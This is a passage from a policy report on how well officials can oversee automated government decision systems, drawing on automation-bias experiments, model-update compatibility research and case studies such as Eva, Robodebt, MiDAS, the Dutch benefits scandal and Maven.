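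| Performance when people have to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of what the system is doing | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

These scores show the direction of an effect but not its size. The team had to use rankings because few of the experiments reported effect sizes. Most of the participants were students.

Failures did the most harm when the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. The average score for taking over was −0.90 among the six experiments that crossed this line, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six seem to have measured it and the same researchers ran both. In the benefits office, the line falls between the tool that ranks files and the system that drafts decisions, because an official who works from a ranked list still has to decide each claim, while one who receives a draft only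 has to react to it.

These findings complicate any rule that requires human supervision as a response to greater autonomy. Such a rule relies on the supervisor most when the system does the most, which is also when the supervisor gets the least practice and knows the least about the case. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes a related "automation conundrum" in which supervisors become less likely to notice critical information and step in effectively as automation becomes more reliable.

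Automation may still be worthwhile despite this finding, because the routine gains may outweigh the losses. For example, a drafting system might lead to 40 wrong decisions in a normal week and 60 in a week when it has a fault. A system that issues decisions itself might make 20 errors in a normal week and 200 in a faulty one, because the official supervising it reacts too late. The more autonomous system makes fewer errors overall if faults affect less than one week in eight. But when a fault does occur, it harms more than three times as many claimants, so the office needs some protection other than the supervising official.

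### Nuclear crews and air traffic control

Almost none of the 18 experiments used experts doing realistic work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested licensed nuclear power plant crews on realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator, with different degrees of automation. With more automation, the crews were more aware of the situation, contrary to the lumberjack prediction, and handled failures no worse.

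Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested failures of the automation. The failures were in the plant, such as a valve that did not close, while the software that guided the crews kept working. Good software should help with a stuck valve. They also objected that eight crews in each condition were too few to rule out a real effect, and that the awareness test asked which readings mattered rather than what the readings were. The crews' own ratings suggested they felt more out of the loop with more automation. *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) answered each objection and kept the original sceptical conclusion. Jamieson and Skraaning have also argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks are a poor guide to performance in complex systems.

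A benefits office can have both kinds of failure. If the population register sends wrong addresses but the AI system works properly, the office is in a similar position to the nuclear crews, and more automated help may well be useful. If the AI system itself misreads a new rent rule, the older experiments are more relevant. An oversight rule that refers only to "failures" does not distinguish between these cases.

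A newer experiment, by Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), tested the second kind of failure. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, 204 students directed simulated air traffic. For half of them, the software highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the student worked out whether they would come too close and what to do. For the other half, the software itself moved one of the aircraft higher. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts.

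Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the conflicts that the software had missed. They did not overlook significantly more of these conflicts, and they raised fewer false alarms. A twelve-second delay may matter a great deal in air traffic control, but in a benefits office it would matter only if letters went out immediately, and a waiting period would remove the problem. The experiment may understate the difficulty of real supervision, because software that fails one time in five keeps its supervisor alert. An official whose system is wrong in 3% of cases gets much less practice at catching errors.

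### Officials and algorithmic advice

Busuioc (2020) points out in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* that most government algorithms advise officials instead of replacing them, and that new biases can arise when officials combine this advice with their own judgment. She and a co-author later tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some believed that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants did not follow the algorithm significantly more than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias in that sense. The comparison cannot show whether they examined either prediction closely enough.

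The second experiment, with 904 participants, gave the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. The tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype one already holds is called selective adherence.

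When the researchers repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, they again found no automation bias, but this time they found no selective adherence either. They suggest that the officials were unusually alert to discrimination because the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had just become a national issue. If they are right, officials tested five years later might behave more like the earlier participants.

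Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just Like I Thought*, gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuition, and explanations did not raise their trust. Such officers could catch some of a faulty system's errors, since they do not accept everything it suggests. But they would also reject good advice that contradicted their biases, so a fair system would do little to correct them.

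Risk scores can change a decision even when the official does not follow them blindly. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviews a series of experiments, including some run with Yiling Chen. An algorithm's advice could make participants' predictions more accurate, but participants usually misjudged when to depart from it, and they used it in racially biased ways.

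In one 2021 experiment, 2,140 members of the public made simulated decisions about releasing defendants before trial and granting government loans. Seeing a risk score made participants give more weight to risk. This reduced the aid they granted by 8.3% in the loan task and increased the racial gap in detention by 1.9% in the pretrial task. A fraud score beside a housing benefit claim could similarly lead officials to think more about fraud and less about hardship. This could happen even if every score was correct, so checking the scores for errors would not reveal it. The results may not carry over to officials making real decisions.

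The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest test with professionals, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers first had 528 people add up numbers against the clock and decide how much borrowed money to return, then trained models to predict who would do well. Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants.

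Of these professionals, 460 decided alone. Another 474 had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants were still just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and overrode the fair model to suit that preference.

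Financial incentives may partly explain this. The researchers paid participants according to how well a chosen applicant had performed, and the generic model had scored higher for accuracy in development (about 92% against 85%, without a separate test set). Following it could therefore seem profitable. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A benefits official has a legal duty of equal treatment and earns nothing from a claimant's success, so she might resist a discriminatory recommendation more often. Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, which suggests that the freedom to disagree is not much use by itself.

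Experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together are still uncommon. Kaya and Bogers (2026) describe such comparisons of fairness as scarce even in hiring, where algorithmic bias has been studied extensively. In the experiments on public decisions, people judge a single score or recommendation. An official supervising an AI agent has to follow a series of searches, letters and payments, any of which could contain a mistake, and none of these experiments shows how well officials would do that.

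### A better model and a worse team

Ferrario and Hatherley warn that an update can mislead people who have learned the old model's weaknesses. Gagan Bansal and colleagues had already shown this experimentally in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). Online workers repeatedly decided whether to accept a simulated AI system's advice, and learned which kinds of case it got wrong. Partway through, the researchers replaced the system with a more accurate version. When the new version made mistakes in cases where workers had learned to trust the AI, the workers and the AI together did worse than before the update.

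To predict this, Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

A score of 100% means that the update introduces no new errors. Correcting old errors does not affect the score.

Suppose the benefits office's old model drafts 1,000 decisions and gets 900 right. All 100 errors are in claims from self-employed people. Officials know this, so they decide those 100 claims from scratch and get 95 right. They sign the other drafts, so the office makes five errors in total.

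One new model gets 940 drafts right. It makes only 20 errors on self-employed claims, but it also gets 40 shared-custody claims wrong that the old model got right, so its compatibility is 860 ÷ 900, or 95.6%. Officials who keep their old habits still recheck the self-employed claims and sign the rest, so the office now makes 45 errors. A second new model gets only 930 drafts right, but all 70 of its errors are on self-employed claims. Its compatibility is 100%, and the office would still make only five errors.

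Officials would presumably notice the shared-custody problem eventually and change what they check. If the office retrains the model every quarter, they may have to learn its errors afresh each time. If the model learns every night, the pattern of errors could change before anyone has recognised it. The workers in the experiment had an easier task, since they handled simple artificial cases in which the AI's mistakes followed a rule.

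Compatibility also exposes a weakness in the office's change plan. In the example that passed its test, the new version refused 18 of the 1,455 deserving claims that the old one had granted, a compatibility of 98.8%. If all 18 are of one kind that officials have stopped checking, officials will sign all 18 refusals. The plan's short note to staff could warn them about these claims, but somebody would have to test whether staff change their habits after reading it.

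Developers can train a new model to be compatible with the old one. Bansal and colleagues do this by adding to the usual training loss a penalty for errors on cases that the old model got right. A larger penalty keeps the new model closer to what its users have learned, but may make it less accurate overall. They tried this on data about reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, and found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates in any of the three.

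Language models have the same problem. Echterhoff and colleagues, in *MUSCLE* (2024), adapted successive versions to the same tasks and found that newer versions got some questions wrong that older ones had answered correctly. An extra training step reduced these new errors by up to 40%, for instance in the move from Llama 1 to Llama 2. The researchers measured the models' answers, not people's decisions, so the study confirms that language model updates can be incompatible but doesn't show how much this hurts users.

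An update can mislead officials in this way only if they have learned to rely on parts of the system's work. A fully automated system has no such officials. Its new errors reach claimants directly, but it makes fewer wrong decisions whenever the model makes fewer errors. In an advisory system, which most laws treat as safer, an improvement to the model can lead to more wrong decisions.

### The case for institutional oversight

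Green examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. All three approaches assume that people can correct an algorithm's mistakes, but Green argues that, according to most of the evidence, they can't. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, so the criticism does not extend to audits or to testing before use.

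Part of the argument comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote about the "ironies of automation" in 1983. An agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff. It then asks the same staff to find the algorithm's mistakes, although judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

The more serious criticism is that human oversight makes bad systems acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score at sentencing as long as they used their discretion, and upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that such a score is pointless if it changes no sentences, and must be good enough to justify its influence if it does. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when people raised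 concerns. An agency that describes its algorithm this way can blame the employee who accepted the opinion if something goes wrong.

Green would instead make agencies justify a system before they use it. An agency would first have to show that the decision is suitable for an algorithm, which depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
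|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people |

Where the table says "mostly" people, the algorithm may help only if rigorous research shows a benefit. An agency that wants people and the algorithm to work together has to test the combination, first with members of the public in cheap laboratory experiments and then with practitioners. It would publish the results, and a democratically accountable body would have to approve the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule for surveillance technology, which city departments may use only after a public meeting and a city council vote.

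This conflicts with the idea that more autonomy always calls for more human involvement. It suggests, as do Germany's limits on automating discretion, that oversight should also depend on the type of decision. A well-tested system for routine decisions could run with almost no human involvement, and too much intervention by officials might make its decisions worse. A system for discretionary decisions would need much stronger justification, even if it only gave advice.

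The economist Walter (2023), writing about the EU's AI Act while it was still a proposal, similarly concluded that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests find that it fails to prevent harm or makes the harm worse.

The evidence for abandoning human checks is weaker than Green suggests, however. Much of it comes from laypeople in simulations, and the Dutch civil servants did better than the theory predicts. Average results can also obscure the value of overrides. If officials override 100 drafts, of which 60 were right and 40 wrong, they add 20 errors on balance, and an agency that counted only errors would remove the check. But if the 60 new errors are small overpayments and the 40 corrections each save a tenancy, claimants are better off with the overrides.

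The alternative is also untested, since no experiment compares agencies that need public approval with agencies that don't. A city council may approve a poor system because the report is long and the vendor is persuasive. Approval also goes out of date. If the benefits office shows in January that its officials can catch the model's errors, that is evidence about January's model and the habits officials have formed with it. After an incompatible update in April, the same officials might miss most of the new errors. The office would have to repeat at least part of the experiment with staff whenever the model starts making different errors, and testing the new model alone would not be enough.

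### Training, screens, workload and planted errors

Training is the most common answer to these findings, but it helps only partly. According to the research that Green reviews, automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify a system's output. In the European experiment, a plain warning about discrimination also did not make participants less likely to follow the generic model. Earlier research found that letting people experience a failure during training affects how they later use automation. This kind of training might therefore reduce the lumberjack effect, but none of the 18 experiments in the 2014 analysis included it.

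Explanations have also had disappointing results. They can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and they did not increase the Dutch police officers' trust in the advice they received. Yet slides from NASA recommend transparency as a way to limit the damage when automation fails, because it keeps people aware of the situation. These findings may be compatible with NASA's recommendation if "transparency" means different things. For example, a note that income contributed 40% of a claimant's score gives the official a reason to accept the score, while a note that the system used March's payslip because April's is missing alerts the official to something that needs checking.

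Better evidence supports asking people for their own answer before they see the system's. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions, but it uses up much of the time the system was supposed to save. If checking a draft takes four minutes, checking drafts for 1,000 claims a week takes about 67 hours. If deciding a claim first and then comparing it with the draft takes 13 minutes, doing so for a random tenth of the claims adds 15 hours a week. An office could spare that time, but the other nine-tenths would benefit only if officials carried the habit over to them.

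Limits on workload are also promising. In the air traffic experiment, the odds of resolving a missed conflict were lower by a factor of about 1.75 for each point that a participant's workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale. For fatigue, the factor was 1.4. But Griffiths and colleagues recorded how busy people felt and did not assign them different workloads, so difficult traffic could have made people feel busier and also miss more conflicts. Several effects from the team's earlier experiment also failed to reappear.

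Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* combined experiments from 2000 to 2025 on adaptive automation, which shifts work between person and machine as conditions change. This automation reliably reduced workload and brought moderate gains in performance and safety. The experiments concern industrial work, and a benefits office would have to be careful about copying the method. If the system took over more decisions whenever officials were busy, claimants who applied in a busy month would get less human attention.

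Planting errors for supervisors to find addresses the boredom of looking for something rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search images for particular objects. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments (2007), people searched more carefully during long periods when targets were rare if they had first had short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback.

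The benefits office could do something similar by adding 50 deliberately wrong drafts to the 1,000 that officials see each week. If 3% of the real drafts are wrong, this would raise the share of wrong drafts to nearly 8% and give officials about 5% more work. Officials would learn straight after each planted case whether they had caught it. The software would have to prevent any planted draft from reaching a claimant. The office would get a weekly estimate of how many errors its officials miss. That estimate would be too low if the planted mistakes were easier to spot than real ones, so the office should take them from errors it discovered on appeal, and replace them when an update changes what the model gets wrong.

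## Field studies and public inquiries on systems in use

Laboratory experiments on supervision leave out many of the pressures officials face at work, such as heavy caseloads, worried managers and the risk of harming a real family. Field studies and public inquiries include these pressures, but they cannot vary a system's autonomy while keeping everything else the same. The best substitute is to compare systems that differed in how much they did alone and in whether they learned. Seven systems from five countries cover most of these combinations.

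### Eva: daily learning within fixed limits

In the summer of 2020, Greece reopened to tourists with enough COVID-19 tests for about a sixth of arriving households. From August until the end of October, a system called Eva decided who would be tested at each of the country's 40 points of entry. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Eva's designers Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, explains how the system chose.

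Each household filled in a form at least a day before arrival, giving its country and region of origin and one member's age and gender. Eva sorted travellers into types, usually by country. Each week it checked whether travellers from any region were testing positive notably more often than others from the same country, and if so made that region a separate type. Age and gender never proved useful, probably because one person filled in the form for a whole household.

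Every day Eva estimated the infection rate for each type of traveller from about the last two weeks of test results. Only about two travellers in 1,000 were infected, so the raw rates were unreliable for countries with few visitors. Eva therefore combined each type's results with the average for countries under the same travel rules. Suppose that average is 0.2% and Eva gives it the weight of 400 tests. If one of 100 travellers from a small country tests positive, the raw rate is 1%, but Eva's estimate is (0.8 + 1)/(400 + 100), or 0.36%.

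Eva then assigned the day's tests one by one, each time to the type with the highest score. A type scored highly if its estimated infection rate was high, or if the estimate was so uncertain that the true rate might be high. Laboratories took up to two days to return results, so Eva could have kept choosing the same type all day. To prevent this, each time Eva assigned a test to a type, it treated its estimate for that type as slightly more certain, which lowered the type's score.

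The allowance for uncertainty meant that Eva kept testing types that looked less infected. Without those tests, it would soon have had no recent results for them and could have missed a sudden outbreak. The designers adjusted Eva so that every type with enough arrivals got at least 500 tests a fortnight, roughly the number needed to tell an infection rate of 0.5% from one of 0.1%.

Eva chose which travellers to test without an official's approval, so it was highly autonomous, but only at that task. Health officials set the number of tests available at each airport, port and land crossing. The designers decided which personal data Eva could use, and left out details such as occupation because they were too invasive. Eva also suggested countries whose travellers should have to show a negative test before arrival, but officials decided, and they added ten countries to the list that summer. The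 designers met the government's COVID-19 committee twice a week. In a companion paper, *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, the designers write that they chose methods that officials could understand and add their own knowledge to.

In August and September, Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have with the same number of tests. In October fewer people arrived, so Greece could test a larger share of them, and the figure fell to 1.36. The advantage of targeting shrinks as a country tests a larger share of arrivals, and disappears if it can test everyone.

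Greece did not run random testing alongside Eva, so the designers reweighted Eva's results to estimate what random testing would have found. Suppose types A and B are equally large, and Eva tests 40% of A and 10% of B. It finds 20 infections in A and one in B. Random testing with the same budget would have tested 25% of each type. Each infection in A therefore counts as 25/40, or 0.625, and the one in B as 25/10, or 2.5. Random testing would have found about 12.5 + 2.5 = 15 infections, compared with Eva's 21.

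This method requires no theory of how the virus spreads, but it works only if every type had some chance of being tested. Exploration therefore made it possible to evaluate Eva as well as to run it. A few infections in rarely tested types can change the result a lot, so the margin of error is wide. In the peak season, random testing would have found 54% as many infections as Eva did, plus or minus about nine percentage points.

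Random testing is also a weak baseline. The value of learning is clearer when Eva is compared with policies that would have used the same forms but chosen travellers by their country's published cases, deaths or share of positive tests. Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections as these policies would have in the peak season, but only 1.09 to 1.14 times as many in October. Eva's developers produced all of these estimates, though they also published their code and summary data.

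Eva received quick feedback, an advantage that most government systems lack. A laboratory reported within two days whether each traveller Eva had picked was infected, so evidence against a wrong estimate arrived quickly. Eva's estimates excluded results more than 16 days old.

### Allegheny County: staff who rejected faulty scores

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child-welfare hotline staff a risk score to help them decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The model had learned from reports made between 2010 and 2014. It used administrative records to predict whether the authorities would later remove a child from home and whether someone would report the child again. Staff saw a single score from 1 to 20. If any child in a report scored 18 or more for removal, the screen labelled the investigation "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's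 approval to close the report without investigating.

A technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some inputs, often as zero. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with those staff had seen. The fault provided a rare natural experiment, because nobody could ethically have planted such errors in real reports of child abuse.

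Staff investigated 66% of all the reports that the screen labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake, even though rejecting a label required a supervisor's approval. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports shown with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Of the families investigated, more than half of those whose scores were too low then received services, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that staff had recognised real problems.

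Staff still investigated most of the families that the fault had wrongly flagged, meaning those whose correct score was below the threshold. Some of those investigations were probably right, because what a caller describes can justify an investigation whatever the score. Staff also did not simply ignore the tool. Before its introduction, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have deserved the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%.

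De-Arteaga and colleagues talked to the county's staff about why this worked. Hotline workers had heard the call themselves and could open the administrative records, which were correct even when the model had received a zero. They had learned the job before the score existed. They saw only a number, without a list of reasons that might have persuaded them not to look further.

These conditions helped staff notice this particular fault because the correct inputs were available on another screen. If the model had given too much weight to a correct input, such as a parent's past use of public services, the records would have matched the model's inputs and staff would have had less reason to suspect an error. Staff also corrected individual cases without exposing the underlying fault. Human review can protect many families while such a fault persists, so someone also has to look for patterns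 in staff overrides.

### Poland: clerks who almost never disagreed

Polish job centres began scoring unemployed people in 2014. The software sorted each person into one of three profiles using 24 questions, eight of which it answered from existing records. It placed about a third of people in the third profile, which excluded them from most programmes and in practice usually meant they got no help. They had no right to appeal. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports that clerks could change a profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases.

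AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* says clerks rarely changed the system's profiles mostly because they lacked time, but also because they feared what supervisors would do if someone later questioned the decision. In 2014 the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people. In 2015, 69% of interviews lasted four minutes or less, which left at most 15 seconds for each question the clerk had to ask. A clerk who changed a profile had to type a justification, and a message warned that the system recorded every change.

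Paperwork and experience can't be the whole explanation, because disagreeing took extra effort in Allegheny County too, and Polish job centres had also allocated places on programmes before the software arrived. Time and information probably mattered more. Hotline workers could compare the score with a call and a set of records, while a Polish clerk had little beyond the short interview that had just produced the score. The clerk also lost nothing by agreeing with the software. In Allegheny County, every flag that staff accepted used up some of the limited capacity for investigations, which gave them a reason to ask whether the family needed one.

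The rates measure slightly different things. The figures of 34% and 43% for rejected labels in Allegheny County cover only the reports with the highest scores, and the score was one of several factors in the decision. The Polish figure covers every profile, and the profile itself determined what help a person could get. Even so, a difference this large is hard to explain by definitions alone.

The Polish override rate also understates how much clerks influenced the results, because clerks entered the answers and could change a profile by choosing a different answer, without overriding it. Interviewees never saw the permitted answers, and the 22 reasons for difficulty finding work did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor entered "too much competition" for a homeless person when the main problem seemed to be the lack of an address. Clerks also had to decide whether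 someone who would move abroad for a good enough wage was "ready" to move abroad. AlgorithmWatch adds that some clerks adjusted the outcome to suit what the unemployed person wanted.

Singapore's guidance on agents recommends using the override rate to monitor oversight, but that rate can mislead. In Poland, a rate close to zero was a sign of weak review, but it did not reflect a good deal of human judgment that nobody had recorded and no claimant could challenge. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same Polish system, finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all affect how well frontline staff can oversee software. A law that gives officials an override button addresses the technology but does not change their caseload.

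Other institutions ended the system. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that it was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, since it scored women differently from men and was more likely to put single mothers, disabled people and rural residents in the third profile. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the tool used. The government then proposed to abolish the tool by December 2019. The court objected to the tool's legal basis, so its objection would have applied even if clerks had changed half of the profiles.

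### The Dutch benefits model: learning with weak review

From 2013 until July 2020, the Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model to select which applications for childcare and rent benefits officials would examine by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as a black box with "self-learning elements".

It is unclear whether the tax authority's model learned continuously while in use or was retrained on a schedule. Scheduled retraining would have given staff a chance to test each version before it scored any families. The Netherlands Court of Audit found no "fully self-learning algorithms" in central government, but this doesn't resolve the question because the tax authority had stopped using the model before the court published its audit.

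According to Amnesty, officials who received a selected application could not see the information behind its risk score. They could examine the application, but could not tell whether a suspicious invoice or the applicant's nationality had raised the score. Payments were also suspended as soon as an application was selected. The human review therefore came after the harm had begun, although a person still formally made the decision.

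Rules that people had written mostly determined what happened next. The tax authority asked selected parents for more evidence but consistently refused to explain what was missing or wrong. It could reclaim everything it had paid because of a missing signature or a late payment of the parent's own share of the costs. Officials could label a parent a fraudster however small the error. If a parent with that label had to repay more than €3,000, or had received more than €10,000 a year, the authority also recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking, and the parent could no longer repay in instalments.

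Some families lost their homes, and the scandal brought down the Dutch cabinet in January 2021. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received compensation of €30,000 or more. Amnesty calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

The model's clearest fault was that it used "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" as a risk factor and gave higher scores to people who were not Dutch. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated how the tax authority used nationality in a scheme that supported about 583,000 households. In July 2020 it concluded that this use was unnecessary and discriminatory.

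A locked model could have discriminated in the same way if people had given it the same input, nationality. Learning could still have made things worse. If the model used officials' findings as new examples, every parent they penalised for a missing signature would have trained it to rate similar parents as risky. The tax authority was also under pressure to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which would have given officials a reason to supply more such examples.

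Amnesty recommends banning public-sector algorithms that keep learning while in use, for decisions that have legal effects, affect people's rights and freedoms, or have a major impact on society. This would probably have ruled out Eva, which determined who had to take a test and self-isolate. Eva also treated people differently according to where they came from. But it learned from laboratory results instead of officials' suspicions, it reserved some tests to check its assumptions, and a traveller it picked by mistake lost only a day or two. A ban on learning would have prevented one problem the Dutch model may have had, but it would also have meant missing the extra infections that Eva found, and it would not have resolved the question of treating people differently by nationality.

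### Robodebt and MiDAS: fixed rules that failed at scale

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. It did not learn, and anyone who knew its formula could predict what it would do. People on benefits reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office held an annual figure. The software divided the annual figure by 26 and compared this average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher and the person did not supply evidence to explain the gap, the system calculated a debt.

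Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no income for each of those 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads her wages over the whole year, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she was on benefits. The formula works only for people with a steady income, which few people who move on and off benefits have.

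Staff had used averaging by hand in a smaller version of the scheme from 2015. The automated version, introduced in 2016, at times sent about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as the department had previously handled in a year. It also left recipients to find payslips that could be several years old. Early government figures showed that about one in five recipients owed nothing once they had explained the discrepancy. The true error rate was higher because these figures left out people who did not reply or could not find the evidence.

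In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid, and it stopped using averages as the only evidence of a debt. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

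The Royal Commission also showed that officials had the information they needed to stop the scheme. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method did not comply with social security law. From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. The department generally did not challenge these rulings, though a challenge might have set a public precedent, and it kept using the method on everyone else. Appeals helped some of the people who made them but did not change the method.

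Michigan's MiDAS system, introduced in October 2013, compared unemployment claims with employers' records and sent the claimant a questionnaire when it found a discrepancy. The questionnaire often went to an online account that people no longer checked once their benefits had ended. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud. It also spread wages evenly over the weeks of a quarter, so, like Robodebt, it could mistake honest reports for false ones.

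The penalty was four times the amount overpaid, plus interest. A claimant whom MiDAS accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 therefore faced a bill of at least $5,000, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds. The agency stopped issuing fraud findings without human involvement in August 2015 and later reviewed its earlier ones:

| How the agency reached the finding of fraud | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
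|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

These figures come closer than any others here to comparing two levels of autonomy in one agency. The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, which supports the idea that a more autonomous system needs more checks. But the agency did not assign cases at random, so staff may have received cases that were easier to judge. Adding staff also did not solve the problem, since 44 of every 100 accusations were still wrong.

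Claimants sued the agency. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process, and the state agreed to settle for $20 million later that year.

A rule that covers only learning systems, such as the French bar on algorithms that revise themselves, would not have prohibited either system. Their results were predictable, but the officials who could foresee them did not act. In some ways a fixed rule is more dangerous than a careless official, because it repeats the same mistake in every similar case until someone with authority stops it. But its mistakes are much easier to diagnose. A court could show that averaging was unlawful by examining the formula, and that finding applied to every debt based on averaging.

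### Maven: human approval at speed

Armed forces cannot undo a strike, whereas benefits agencies can repay money, even if they cannot always make up for other losses. The United States relies on human approval to prevent wrongful strikes. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested that approach. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab.

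The cause is in dispute. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, warnings that commanders ignored, and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026.

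A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but people could have spent longer on each, because many teams could have worked in parallel and commanders could have approved some targets before the war. If 20 teams shared the work equally, each would have had almost half an hour per target. To judge the oversight, investigators would need to know how long the reviewers of the Minab target took, how old their images were, and whether they had information from outside the system, as hotline workers in Allegheny County did. If the approvers and the software in Iran both relied on the same outdated record, the approvers would not have found the school by studying that record for longer.

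The case also shows a gap in rules that base oversight on a system's autonomy. Software that proposes targets for a person to approve would normally not need the senior review that the Pentagon requires for autonomous weapons, however fast the proposals arrive.

### The seven systems compared

| System | What it did without approval | Learning in use | Stakes for the person affected | Human oversight | Outcome |
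|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva, Greece | Chose whom to test | Daily | A test and a day or two of isolation | Officials set test numbers and travel rules | 1.85 times as many infections found as with random testing, in peak season |
| Allegheny County | Scored reports | None reported | An investigation, or missed abuse | Staff decided, with full records | Staff rejected 43% of mistaken "mandatory" labels |
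| Job centres, Poland | Assigned a profile | None | Loss of help with finding work | Clerks could change profiles | Clerks changed 0.58%; government moved to abolish it |
| Benefits model, Netherlands | Selected families, whose payments then stopped | Yes, but how often is unclear | Loss of income, large debts | Officials reviewed cases without reasons for the score | Discrimination by nationality |
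| Robodebt, Australia | Calculated debts | None | Debts that people did not owe | Mainly appeals | At least A$1.76 billion claimed unlawfully |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Issued findings of fraud | None | Fourfold penalties | None in 40,195 of the findings reviewed | 85% of those findings wrong |
| Maven, United States | Helped to propose targets | Not public | Death | A person approves each strike, according to Amodei | Role in the Minab strike disputed |

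Whether someone received independent evidence about a system's errors, and had the time and authority to act on it, is a better guide to the system's success than its autonomy or whether it learns. Neither autonomy nor learning distinguishes the successes from the failures. Eva and Robodebt both acted without an official, while the Polish clerks and the Allegheny County hotline workers both had the final say. Laboratories supplied independent evidence about Eva's errors, and calls and records supplied it in Allegheny County. In Australia, legal advice and tribunal rulings supplied it, but the people who received it let the scheme continue.

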